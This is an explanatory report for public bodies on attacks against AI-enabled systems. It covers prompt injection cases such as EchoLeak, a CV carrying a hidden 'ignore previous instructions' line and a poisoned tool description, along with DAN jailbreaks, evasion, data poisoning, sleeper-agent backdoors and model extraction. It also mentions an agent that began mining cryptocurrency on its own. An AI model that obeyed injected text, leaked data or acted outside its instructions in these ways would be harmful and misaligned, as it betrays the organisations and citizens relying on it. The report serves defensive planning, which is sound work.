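# Preparing government organisations for attacks on AI systems and conventional systems

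## What counts as an attack on an AI system?

Public bodies are government departments, agencies, local authorities and other organisations that the state funds or controls to serve the public. They depend on computers for almost everything they do. Most of those computers run conventional systems, which contain no trained model, such as a payments database, an email server or a website. In recent years public bodies have added AI-enabled systems, in which a trained model does part of the work. A trained model is software whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. An AI-enabled system also includes the software, data, accounts and people around the model, and an attacker can target any of them.

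An attack is a deliberate attempt to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means only the right people can read the information. Integrity means data and outputs are correct and nobody has tampered with them. Availability means the service works when people need it.

The word "deliberate" excludes errors and failures that no attacker caused. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that the British government's public chatbot scored 90% for accuracy in its latest tests, so it gives some wrong or incomplete answers even when nobody attacks it. *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), a guide from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE), includes a case study of a failure that involved no attack. The American property company Zillow lost around $300 million in 2021 because its pricing model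 misjudged a fast-changing housing market.

### What public bodies use AI for

Few government services used machine learning in 2020, when *Security and Privacy Considerations for Machine Learning Models* (Sehatbakhsh, Daw and colleagues) warned that users of such services could also attack them. By 2025, 56 American federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI, about half of them in service or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* reports that these uses vary by agency, with law enforcement accounting for 54% at the Department of Justice and health care for 45% at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

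Office assistants draft, summarise and search documents for staff. The Pentagon's platform, GenAI.mil, had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million by September 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, 2026). It offers military versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, and much of the work they can help with is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. Small civilian agencies buy the same kind of tool off the shelf. The US International Trade Commission uses Microsoft's Copilot to transcribe meetings, sort incoming email and write first drafts, with at most 100 users per task (USITC, *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases*, 2026).

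Public chatbots answer questions from anyone. GOV.UK Chat opened to all users of the government's phone app in spring 2026. In the seven weeks before the official launch, with no publicity, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The American counterpart, America.gov, draws on more than 29,000 official sources. It only gives information so far, but *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports plans to add forms, applications and renewals from 2027.

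The public does not see fraud and risk models at work. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses one to check requests for Universal Credit (UC) advances, which new claimants can ask for before their first regular payment. The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. An employee reviews the high-risk requests mixed with a random sample, without being told which are which. In 2024–25 the model was about three times better at finding fraud risk than random selection. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) says the department had four more models in development or testing. The direct saving has been modest. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* puts it at under £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected.

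The human check in that process protects honest claimants from wrong flags, but it offers less protection against fraudulent requests that the model misses. The department can approve those requests automatically unless they fall into the random sample or another fraud control catches them. An attacker would therefore aim for a low score, to make it less likely that an employee sees the request.

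An AI agent takes actions through tools and accounts, such as sending an email or changing a record. Ukraine's Diia.AI, an early government example, produces a residency certificate within minutes of a resident asking for one in the chat, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026). The agent also notifies drivers of traffic fines and sends them a payment link. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* reports that by March 2026, before the agent reached the phone app, more than 200,000 people had used it and it had issued over 6,000 certificates.

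### The parts of an AI-enabled system

GOV.UK Chat is a good system to take apart, because the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or DSIT, published a detailed technical record of it in October 2025, while it was still on trial. A question passes through these steps:

1. The user signs in to the app and types a question. Ordinary software looks for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds any.
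2. A large language model, which is a model that reads and writes text, sorts the question into a category that determines how the system will respond.
3. A smaller model converts the question into a string of numbers that represents its meaning. The software uses those numbers to search a store of GOV.UK pages for passages with a similar meaning.
4. The language model writes an answer from those passages.
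5. A further pass through a language model checks the draft for tone, quality and unwanted advice. The user then receives the answer with links to the source pages.

Only some of those steps involve a model, and the Government Digital Service did not build the models it uses. The table below lists the parts, with an example of what an attacker could damage in each. GOV.UK Chat has no tools for taking action, so the row on tools describes an agent such as Diia.AI.

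| Part | In GOV.UK Chat | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Anthropic's Claude, in Amazon's cloud | An outsider copies the model or extracts data from it | The model gives false or harmful answers | A flood of queries uses up the computing power or the budget |
| Training data | Held by Anthropic | Personal records leak | Planted examples teach the model errors | Loss of the data prevents retraining |
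| Instructions | Text telling the model to rely on GOV.UK content | Users learn the hidden rules and look for gaps | An intruder rewrites the rules | Garbled instructions stop useful answers |
| Connected documents | About 100,000 GOV.UK pages | Little to lose here, since the pages are public | A false page produces false answers | An empty store leaves nothing to answer from |
| Tools | None that act for the user | An agent sends records to an outsider | An agent issues a false certificate | An agent deletes records that a service needs |
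| Accounts | Public sign-ins, staff logins, cloud accounts | An intruder reads stored conversations | An intruder changes settings or code | An intruder switches the service off |
| Suppliers | Anthropic, Amazon, Google | A breach at a supplier exposes data | A supplier ships a tampered component | A supplier's outage takes the service down |

The importance of each part varies widely between AI systems. The Government Digital Service trains no model, so it has to rely on Anthropic to keep the training data clean. The DWP trains its fraud model on the outcomes of past requests and retrains it when performance drops, so it must protect those records itself. Connected documents also matter more in some systems than in others. GOV.UK Chat searches public pages, whereas an office assistant may search personnel files.

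Confidentiality also covers how a model reaches its results. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues imagine a dishonest loan broker who repeatedly queries a government risk model until he has worked out its thresholds, then uses them to his advantage. The DWP evidently has a similar concern, since it withholds its fraud model's architecture, datasets and processing methods under a freedom-of-information exemption.

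People tend to overlook the records that a system accumulates. The *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice* says the service stores users' conversations, and DSIT gives the period as 12 months. The initial filter catches email addresses because software can recognise their pattern, but it lets through a sentence about a debt or an illness. The Australian Signals Directorate (2023), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, advises organisations to treat an AI system's logs as sensitive data and to include prompts and user feedback among the assets they protect.

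### Target, method and tools

The phrase "AI attack" can refer to three separate facts about an attack, and discussions of the subject often run them together. NCSC-IE's survey of Irish public bodies, for instance, asked about AI-generated phishing, prompt injection and staff use of unapproved AI tools in a single list of AI risks. A body that wants to defend itself against any of these has to separate the following:

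- **The target** is the system whose data, outputs or service the attacker wants to damage. It may be AI-enabled or conventional.
- **The method** is the kind of weakness that the attacker exploits. An AI-specific attack exploits how a model learns or handles input. A conventional attack relies on stolen passwords, unpatched software, deception of staff or similar means.
- **The tools** are what the attacker works with. In an AI-assisted attack they include AI, whatever the target.

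Target and method combine in four ways.

*AI-enabled target, AI-specific method.* During two public trials of GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service counted 508 attempts at jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into giving an answer its rules forbid. These made up about 2% of the roughly 26,000 questions, and the service says its safeguards stopped them all. That is reassuring, but the count would not include any jailbreak the team failed to recognise, and curiosity probably explains many of the attempts.

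*AI-enabled target, conventional method.* NCSC-IE describes a hypothetical case in which a tax authority uses AI agents to triage filings and trigger refunds. A criminal exploits an ordinary software vulnerability in the platform that runs the agents, then makes the agents skip fraud checks and pay out false refunds at scale. In a simpler real case outside government, attackers in 2024 used flaws in Ray, a popular open-source framework for running AI workloads, to run their own code and steal data from companies' AI computers.

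*Conventional target, AI-specific method.* The attacker uses the model to reach something else, such as a mailbox or a document store. NCSC-IE describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that came to light in 2025. An attacker could send an email containing instructions for the assistant. When Copilot later retrieved that email to answer a user's question, it would follow the instructions and send private information to the attacker, without the user clicking on anything. Such an attack requires an assistant that handles both outsiders' text and internal information. The USITC has this arrangement because it lets Copilot sort its incoming email, though this does not mean that anyone has attacked the agency this way.

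Some attacks use conventional methods against conventional systems, with no AI involved. In May 2017, for example, the WannaCry ransomware spread through unpatched Windows computers and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England.

Whether an attacker uses AI does not determine whether the attack is on an AI system. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write a convincing email to a payroll clerk is carrying out an AI-assisted attack, but the target, method and defences are all conventional. Someone who types a jailbreak by hand is attacking an AI-enabled system without using AI.

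An adversary who knows nothing about AI can therefore still do serious damage to an AI-enabled system. Suppose a thief uses a fake login page to steal a password from a member of the GOV.UK Chat team, and the system requires no second check. The thief could use that person's permissions to read months of stored questions and answers. A cloud administrator's password would probably also let the thief rewrite the model's instructions, swap the documents it draws on, or turn the service off. The password of someone who publishes pages on GOV.UK might be enough to change the chatbot's answers, because an automatic feed updates the document store whenever a page changes. In separate guidance on using AI, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends phishing-resistant login methods for AI systems and their training data, because unauthorised access can lead to data poisoning (planting bad examples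 in the training data) and theft of the model.

AI-enabled systems may be more exposed than other systems to this kind of intruder. NCSC-IE notes that they often need elevated access to data, and that agents in particular hold privileged credentials and connect models to live systems. An intruder who takes over an agent's account gains the agent's access to those systems and data.

### Flaws to patch and weaknesses to contain

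The method of attack matters for planning because the remedies differ. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the outbreak, and the worm could not spread through that flaw to computers with the patch installed. Usually, somebody finds a conventional software flaw, the supplier corrects it, and the public body is responsible for installing the correction in time.

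A weakness in a model often has no equivalent fix. In prompt injection, an attacker places text where a language model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. This works because models cannot reliably separate legitimate instructions from malicious content in the material they process, which NCSC-IE calls the fundamental vulnerability. Jailbreaking has also been hard to prevent. Early users of ChatGPT got round its safety rules by asking it to play a character called DAN, for "Do Anything Now". The Australian Signals Directorate recounts that OpenAI's fixes failed several times against new versions of the prompt. Models have improved a great deal since then, but when the UK's AI Security Institute and other testers examined GOV.UK Chat in 2025, they found it resilient overall and still warned that nobody could guarantee that every attempt would fail.

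This contrast has exceptions. A supplier can close a particular route such as EchoLeak, and developers can make models harder to manipulate. Some conventional weaknesses, such as staff being deceived, also have no patch. But a public body is likely to wait a long time for a supplier to fix prompt injection the way Microsoft fixed Windows. Until then, it has to assume that the model will sometimes do what an attacker wants, and limit the resulting harm.

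An IT team can install patches on a schedule throughout a system's life. Containment depends mostly on what the model can read and do, which managers decide when they commission the service. GOV.UK Chat reads public pages and takes no actions, so a successful jailbreak would normally just show a bad answer to the person who attempted it. The same attack on an agent with access to personal records could produce a false official document or disclose somebody else's data. When America.gov begins to handle applications and renewals, the harm from a successful attack could grow even if the model is no easier to manipulate.

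## How do attacks on AI systems work?

An AI model learns its behaviour from data and then applies it to the input it receives. An attacker can interfere at either stage, and neither stage exists in a conventional system. Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify these attacks. They exclude attacks on the computers and accounts around a model, which they leave to ordinary cybersecurity.

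The taxonomy separates predictive AI, which sorts or scores things, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The DWP's fraud model is predictive and GOV.UK Chat is generative. An attacker may target the confidentiality, integrity or availability of either kind. With generative AI, an attacker may also aim for misuse, which means getting round a model's restrictions to obtain help its developer meant it to refuse.

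Vassilev and colleagues also classify attacks by what the attacker controls and knows. An attacker might control some of the training data, the source code, the finished model's inputs, or its parameters, which are the numbers it learned in training. Many attackers can only send queries and read the results. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test systems against the worst case. Black-box attacks are the most practical because they use the same interface as ordinary users. Keeping a model's design secret therefore makes some attacks on a public body harder but does not prevent them.

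On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) published a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102, with comments open until 18 December. The draft classifies attacks in a similar way to the 2025 edition but focuses on AI agents and lists attacks on them in a separate index. It uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, where the 2025 edition uses "AI". Every attack in the 2025 edition has a code, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection, so a public body can state in a contract exactly which attacks a supplier must test for.

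### Prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the malicious text into the system. Jailbreaking is the best-known form. Another form gets the model to disclose its hidden instructions. NCSC-IE reports that a Stanford student did this with Microsoft's Bing Chat. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model and no access beyond an ordinary user's. Public chatbots are the most exposed, but attackers usually gain little unless the chatbot can look up other people's records or take actions. A user can also send queries that take an unusual amount of computing, which slows the service for everyone else or increases its running costs.

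In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in material that the model will read, so they may never access the system directly. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives an example in the December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruitment tool uses a language model to score CVs, and an applicant hides a line of text in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

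The applicant in that example had to guess that a model would read the CV and roughly what its task would be. Beyond that, an attacker only needs a channel that carries outsiders' text to the model. Public bodies have many such channels. A company can delete unsolicited mail, but a public body often has a duty to read applications, complaints, tenders, appeals and consultation responses, which exposes any AI assistant that sorts or summarises them.

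What an attacker can gain from a prompt injection depends on the data and tools available to the model. If the model only writes summaries, the attacker can slant a summary in their own favour, though an official who reads the original may notice. If it can also search internal files and send messages, the attacker can steal information, as the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot would have allowed. NCSC-IE warns that an injection can also run commands in connected systems and help an intruder move through a network.

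### Why a language model cannot tell instructions from data

A language model receives its input as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents all go into that sequence. The model then calculates a probability for every token that could come next:

P(next token | all the tokens so far)

The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The calculation does not enforce a distinction between tokens that are commands and tokens that are only material to work on. Developers can put markers around a document and train the model to ignore commands inside them. This helps, but the markers are also tokens, and the model's tendency to ignore the commands is learned from examples, so a sufficiently persuasive or unusual document can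 still override it.

Better markers would not remove another difficulty, which is that the text of a document often should affect what the model does. If a citizen writes to ask for a form in large print, for example, a useful assistant will act on that request. An assistant that ignored all requests in letters would be safe from injection but of little use for handling correspondence.

Security specialists often compare prompt injection with SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to most databases. Suppose a website lets staff search for a claimant by surname, and builds its database command by pasting in whatever the user typed. Somebody who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can make the database run it. David C notes that this weakness has been around for nearly 30 years and can let an attacker extract or change an entire database. ThreatDown's *Prompt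 injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC* reports that the NCSC itself made the comparison in an earlier warning.

Prompt injection has the same cause as SQL injection. In both cases a developer mixes trusted commands with untrusted text, and the system acts on the text. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a gap in it and supplies the untrusted text, such as a surname, separately. The database then treats the surname as data, not as part of the command, whatever characters it contains. This remedy is not available for a language model, because the model has no separate channel for untrusted text. Blocking suspicious phrases does not make up for this, because an attacker can keep rewording the same request.

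David C calls the comparison dangerous because an experienced web developer who accepts it will look for the equivalent of a parameterised query, and may believe a vendor who offers one. He prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using them for that person. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with a language model they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage. He thinks an organisation should plan for the worst an outsider could do with direct access to the model's tools.

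His argument is about current language models, and he says only that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. A different design might one day keep commands and content apart, but developers have not produced one so far. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026. In the same month, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. NIST concluded that the proof supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems, which suggests that a model cannot be secured once and for all.

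SQL injection peaked around 2010, after developers had put databases behind a large share of the world's websites without protecting them, and it took a decade of breaches to change their habits. David C fears that organisations are now adding language models to their services in the same way. Prompt injection could turn out to be more or less harmful than SQL injection. A single SQL flaw often exposed a whole database, while an injected prompt can cause anything from a silly answer to a large theft, depending on what the designers connected to the model.

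### What changes when the model can act

An agent consists of at least one generative model and software that equips it with tools, according to *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. Some agents contain several smaller agents and software to coordinate them. Each connection between a model and a tool, or between two agents, carries text that a model will read, so each is another possible route for prompt injection.

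An AI agent decides which tool to use by reading a short description of each one, and attackers can put instructions in those descriptions. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts an attack of this kind that the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated in April 2025. The researchers built a tool that supposedly supplied a random fact of the day, and connected it to an agent that could also send WhatsApp messages. The tool's description was harmless at first, but it later changed to include instructions about the WhatsApp tool, and the agent sent the user's message history to the attacker's number. Asking the user for permission offered little protection, because the agent misused a tool that the user had already approved. Public bodies are exposed to this attack wherever they connect an agent to tools that outsiders maintain.

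An agent may also keep notes between sessions. If an attacker gets a malicious instruction into that memory, or into a configuration file the agent loads at startup, one injection can affect every later session. *Prompt injection is not the new SQL injection* (Heaton, 2026) summarises a paper by the security researcher Bruce Schneier and others that describes such attacks as a form of malware with seven stages. The attacker gets in through a prompt, overcomes the model's safety rules and finds out what tools it has. The malicious instructions then stay in memory, fetch new commands from the internet and spread to other users or systems before the final theft or fraud. Few attacks would need all seven stages, but the sequence shows that much of the damage comes after the injection, at points where ordinary software can still intervene.

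NCSC-IE uses the term "excessive agency" for an agent that has more functions, permissions or freedom than its job requires. This design fault makes attacks worse. An agent can also do harm without any attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA call an agent's action "uninstructed" if neither its operator nor an adversary directed it. NCSC-IE gives the example of an experimental agent that began mining cryptocurrency on its own. Staff who discover a strange payment may not know at first whether an attack or a malfunction caused it.

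### Evasion

Evasion attacks target predictive models. The attacker alters an input, often in a way that a person would not notice, so that the model makes a wrong prediction. Vassilev and colleagues cite cases in which altered images made a vision system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and people wearing glasses fooled face recognition.

Suppose a benefits agency uses a simple scoring model to detect fraud. The model adds 30 points for a new bank account, 25 for an address that appears on other claims and 20 for a phone number with no history, and it flags any claim that scores above 60. A fraudster with all three features scores 75. Changing only the phone number lowers the score to 55, so the model no longer flags the claim. Real models combine many more features in more complicated ways, but an attacker still looks for the easiest change that will alter the model's decision.

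A white-box attacker can calculate that change. A black-box attacker has to submit variations and observe the results, which is easier when the system responds quickly and in detail. A website that returns a risk score within seconds, for example, lets an attacker test many variations. The DWP's process reveals much less. Its employees also review a random sample, so a fraudster who notices a review cannot tell whether the score or chance caused it. Defenders also benefit when inputs are hard to change. An attacker can adjust any pixel in a digital photograph, but cannot as easily invent a ten-year employment record.

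An evasion attack causes a model to make a wrong decision in the attacker's favour, such as approving a payment, allowing a border crossing or letting a parcel escape inspection. Fraud models, identity checks and customs screening are exposed, as are some systems that managers may not think of as AI. Vassilev and colleagues list evasion attacks on models that detect malware, malicious PDFs and network intrusions. A council that has never commissioned an AI service may rely on such a model in its antivirus software.

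### Data poisoning

An attacker may plant or alter training examples to make the model worse in general or wrong about a few chosen cases. The attacker may also do this to create a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular pattern called the trigger.

The main obstacle to poisoning a model is getting access to its training data. An outsider who submits claims to a benefits agency contributes examples to its future training data but does not control the labels, because staff decide which claims were fraudulent. Researchers have developed "clean-label" attacks that work without control of the labels, but these are harder to carry out. An employee who can edit the recorded outcomes controls both the examples and the labels. In either case, the attack has no effect until somebody retrains the model on the altered data.

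An attacker may need to control only a small part of the training data. GovCIO Media's *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats* reports that Alina Oprea, who co-wrote the taxonomy, told NIST that a few dozen samples can be enough. In a set of 100,000 records, 50 samples would be 0.05%, too few to find by reading a random selection. However, the attacker still needs a way to insert those samples, which is harder when the database is well guarded.

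Crude poisoning takes hardly any skill. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce offensive messages within a day by sending it abuse. NCSC-IE gives the hypothetical example of a disgruntled employee at an electricity grid operator who alters records of past consumption. The operator's AI tools then make misleading forecasts and misdirect power, causing shortages in some areas and overloads in others. The employee would need access to the records but no understanding of machine learning.

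The models most exposed to poisoning are those that a public body trains on its own records and those that learn from what the public sends in. People sometimes also use the term when a false page enters the document store of a service such as GOV.UK Chat, although the language model there only looks pages up and does not learn from them. A public body can delete a false page in minutes, but may have to retrain a poisoned model on clean data.

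### Tampering with a model or its supply chain

An attacker who can access a model can change its parameters directly instead of influencing it through examples. This is called model poisoning, and the changes can be tiny. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units of calculation that make up a model, could turn a capable agent model into a "sleeper agent" with a hidden malicious behaviour. The same research found that leading AI agents could spot the edits, so defenders may be able to catch this kind of tampering if they can examine the model's parameters.

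Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until it meets the trigger and testers do not know what the trigger is. To use the backdoor, the attacker must include the trigger in an input to the finished model. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor poisoning was the only attack in the research literature that needed control over both the training data and the later inputs. The need to control inputs does little to protect a public service, because anyone may fill in a form.

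Attackers can reach a model in several ways. They can break into the place where a public body develops it, compromise a supplier, or publish a tampered model or dataset and wait for somebody to download it. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can make coding agents run malicious code. Publishing a tampered model or dataset requires no access to the victim, but the attacker has little control over who downloads it.

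In one of NCSC-IE's scenarios, a state-sponsored group enters a public body's development environment and alters a medical diagnostic tool, which then leaks patient records and recommends the wrong treatments. The group inserts "data exfiltration scripts" into the model, a description that conflates malicious code with changes to the model's parameters. Parameters are numbers and cannot run a script, but some model file formats can also carry program code, which may run when someone opens the file. This code is conventional malware, and a public body can look for it with conventional tools, whereas a backdoor in the parameters needs specialist examination.

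Organisations that download open models, or train them further, are the most exposed but also the best placed to inspect them. An organisation that rents a model through the cloud never holds the file, so an attacker would have to get past a large supplier's defences. If the attacker succeeded, the customer could do little to detect it. Attackers could in theory also interfere with the hardware that runs the model. The UK's NCSC lists this among its seven attack classes and calls for more research on it, according to dig.watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*.

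### Extraction of a model or its training data

Extraction needs only query access, but a lot of it. To extract a model, the attacker sends a systematic series of queries and uses the answers to work out its parameters or build an imitation. For the simplest models this is school algebra. If a model multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight and adds a constant,

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

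it has *n* + 1 unknown numbers, and *n* + 1 well-chosen queries with exact scores are enough to find them all. A model with ten inputs would give itself away in eleven queries. If the service returns only "approved" or "refused", each answer carries far less information and the attacker needs many more. Large models have too many parameters for this approach, so the attacker normally settles for a copy that behaves similarly.

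When a model is stolen, a company loses intellectual property, but a public body usually has more reason to worry about how the thief will use the copy. With a copy of a fraud model, a criminal can practise evading detection in private, as often as necessary. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues describe a hypothetical dishonest loan broker who does essentially this. Any service that gives outsiders instant scores is exposed to this kind of theft, including eligibility calculators and risk tools that other organisations can query.

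Other attacks aim to extract information about the training data. Membership inference tests whether a particular person's record was in the training set. It works because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. If the training set consisted of patients at an addiction clinic, a positive result reveals private information even though the model never discloses a record. Model inversion reconstructs the sensitive data, or some features of it, from the model's outputs. An attacker may also be able to get a generative model to reproduce passages of its training text word for word.

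These attacks require statistical skill, and membership inference and inversion often produce only a probability or an approximation. They are a concern for health, tax and police models that are trained on personal records and that outsiders can query. A chatbot that reveals a confidential file from its document store is a different and simpler case, because the file was never in the training data and the attacker probably just asked for it or used prompt injection.

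### A tax agent that pays false refunds

In a hypothetical case from NCSC-IE, a criminal combines AI-specific and conventional steps to attack a tax authority's AI agent platform. The platform relies on a commercial language model from OpenAI and on open-source software that runs the agents. The agents pay false refunds, and the criminal takes taxpayers' data as well as money.

| Step in the scenario | How it works | Type |
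|---|---|---|
| 1. Entry | The criminal exploits a vulnerability in the agent platform | Conventional |
| 2. Control of the agents | The criminal makes them bypass the fraud checks | Conventional if the criminal edits code, settings or permissions; AI-specific if the criminal feeds the model misleading text |
| 3. Removal of warnings | The agents deactivate red flags and misclassify legitimate filings | The same as step 2 |
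| 4. Payment | The agents trigger the automated refund process many times over | Conventional: the payment system obeys an authorised account |
| 5. Theft of data | The criminal copies taxpayers' records through the agents' connections | Conventional: the agents already had this access |

NCSC-IE says that the criminal manipulates the agents in steps 2 and 3, but not how. Someone who has already broken into the platform would probably choose the conventional method, since changing a setting is more reliable than steering a model with prompts. In that case the entire attack is conventional, and the criminal needs to understand software vulnerabilities and tax refunds but not how language models work.

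If the platform has no such vulnerability, a criminal could instead file a tax return with an attachment containing hidden instructions for the agent that reads it. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, is specific to AI systems and requires no access beyond a taxpayer's right to file. In other respects the criminal is worse off, because they cannot see which tools the agents have or how the checks work, and would probably need several attempts, each of which leaves a tax return on file. A successful injection may affect only that one return, unless the agents share a memory or can open other people's cases. Poisoning would be even less promising, because the body does not train the language model.

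Steps 4 and 5 are the same in both versions. The payment system receives a valid instruction from an account with permission to give it, whether the criminal reached the agent through a software flaw or an attachment.

### The attacks in order of difficulty

This section orders the attacks from least to most demanding. The order is a judgement based on what Vassilev and colleagues say each attack requires, as they do not rank the attacks themselves. The order assumes an outsider who starts with no special access and wants a useful result.

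| Rank | Attack | Skill | Access | What makes it easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct prompt injection | Low: plain language and patience | An ordinary user's | Prompts that other people have published |
| 2 | Indirect prompt injection | Low to moderate: higher if an agent must carry out several steps | Any channel for outsiders' text | Ready-made tools; knowledge of the agent's functions |
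| 3 | Evasion | Moderate | Ability to submit inputs and see some result | Fast, detailed results; a copy of the model |
| 4 | Extraction of a model or its training data | Moderate to high: programming and statistics | Many queries | Exact scores; no limit on queries |
| 5 | Data poisoning | Low to spoil a model, high to plant something hidden | Control over some training data | A model that learns from the public; help from an insider |
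| 6 | Tampering with a model or its supply chain | High | The model's files, its development environment or a supplier | A body that downloads models without checking their origin |

Oprea thinks most of these attacks are fairly easy and require little knowledge of the system. That fits the attacks at the top of the table better than those at the bottom. Poisoning a dataset or editing a model may take modest effort once an attacker has the right access, but getting that access is the hard part for most outsiders. The ranking is also less certain in the middle than at the ends. For example, evading a model that gives no feedback could easily be harder than extracting one that returns exact scores.

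The skill needed for an attack can fall quickly once somebody packages the attack for others to use. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents. Attacks in the second rank may therefore soon require almost as little skill as those in the first.

Insider access affects the ranking more than anything else. A records clerk can poison data, and an engineer with access to the model's files can replace them, without overcoming any of the barriers that put those attacks at the bottom of the table. An outsider can gain the same access by conventional means, such as stealing the engineer's password. This gives them the access needed for the attack ranked sixth, and if they only want to break the model or swap it for a worse one, they need very little of the skill that attack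 usually takes.

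## Which adversaries would attack a public body's AI?

Threat assessment means working out who might attack an organisation, what they want and what they can do. A hostile threat needs intent, capability and opportunity. Intent is an adversary's wish to cause a particular harm to a particular kind of target. Capability is the skill, money, access and time they can bring to the attack. Opportunity is an opening at the target, such as an unpatched server or an AI agent that reads letters from outsiders.

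An attack happens only if the adversary has a motive, the necessary skill and an opportunity. Suppose a criminal wants a false tax refund and knows how to hide instructions for a language model in a document. If the tax authority doesn't let language models read attachments, that method will fail, and the criminal will have to find another.

Some frameworks treat opportunity as part of capability. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, defines capability as resources, skill, knowledge and opportunity. Treating opportunity separately is more useful for a public body, because the body can remove opportunities for attack without knowing anything about the potential attackers, whereas it has little influence over their intentions or skills.

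### Rating an adversary

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30) provides scales for rating an adversary's capability, intent and targeting. Targeting is how narrowly and persistently an adversary chooses its victims. The table below condenses the three scales.

| Rating | Score | Capability | Intent | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 10 | Very sophisticated and well resourced; can create openings for continuous, coordinated attacks | To cripple or destroy a core function; hides its methods only as far as the goal requires | Studies one organisation persistently, along with its staff, suppliers or partners |
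| High | 8 | Sophisticated, with significant resources; can support several coordinated attacks | To impede critical parts of a core function, now or later; takes great care to avoid detection | Studies one organisation persistently, especially its key functions and staff |
| Moderate | 5 | Moderate skill and resources; can support several attacks | To gain a foothold and take or change specific sensitive information, or disrupt computers; tries to avoid detection | Uses public information to pursue particular high-value organisations |
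| Low | 2 | Limited skill and resources; can support one attack | To take sensitive information or disrupt computers; does not care about detection | Chooses a class of organisations and attacks whichever gives it a chance |
| Very low | 0 | Very limited skill and resources | To disrupt or deface; does not care about detection | May have no particular target |

The scores help to sort adversaries, but an adversary with a capability score of 8 is not four times as capable as one with a 2. NIST also offers a finer scale from 0 to 100, on which "moderate" covers 21 to 79, so two assessors can use the word for very different adversaries.

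NIST's intent scale suits spies and saboteurs better than fraudsters. It combines the harm an adversary wants to cause with how carefully the adversary hides. A person who files one false benefit claim cares a great deal about avoiding detection, which points to a moderate or high rating, but does not want to gain a foothold in the agency's computers or impede its work. NIST expects organisations to adapt the scales, and a benefits agency would need to add a description that fits fraud.

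NIST's capability ratings are also vague, since "significant resources" could mean very different amounts. A report on protecting AI models from theft by RAND (2024), an American research organisation, gives firmer definitions. It sorts attacks into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same levels to the theft of AI developers' research. The last column below approximately matches the two scales, based on their wording.

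| Level | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers | Nearest NIST capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Very low |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone | Low |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups; also insiders | Moderate |
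| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, for a year | Up to $10 million | Many of the leading state-sponsored groups | High |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities | Very high |

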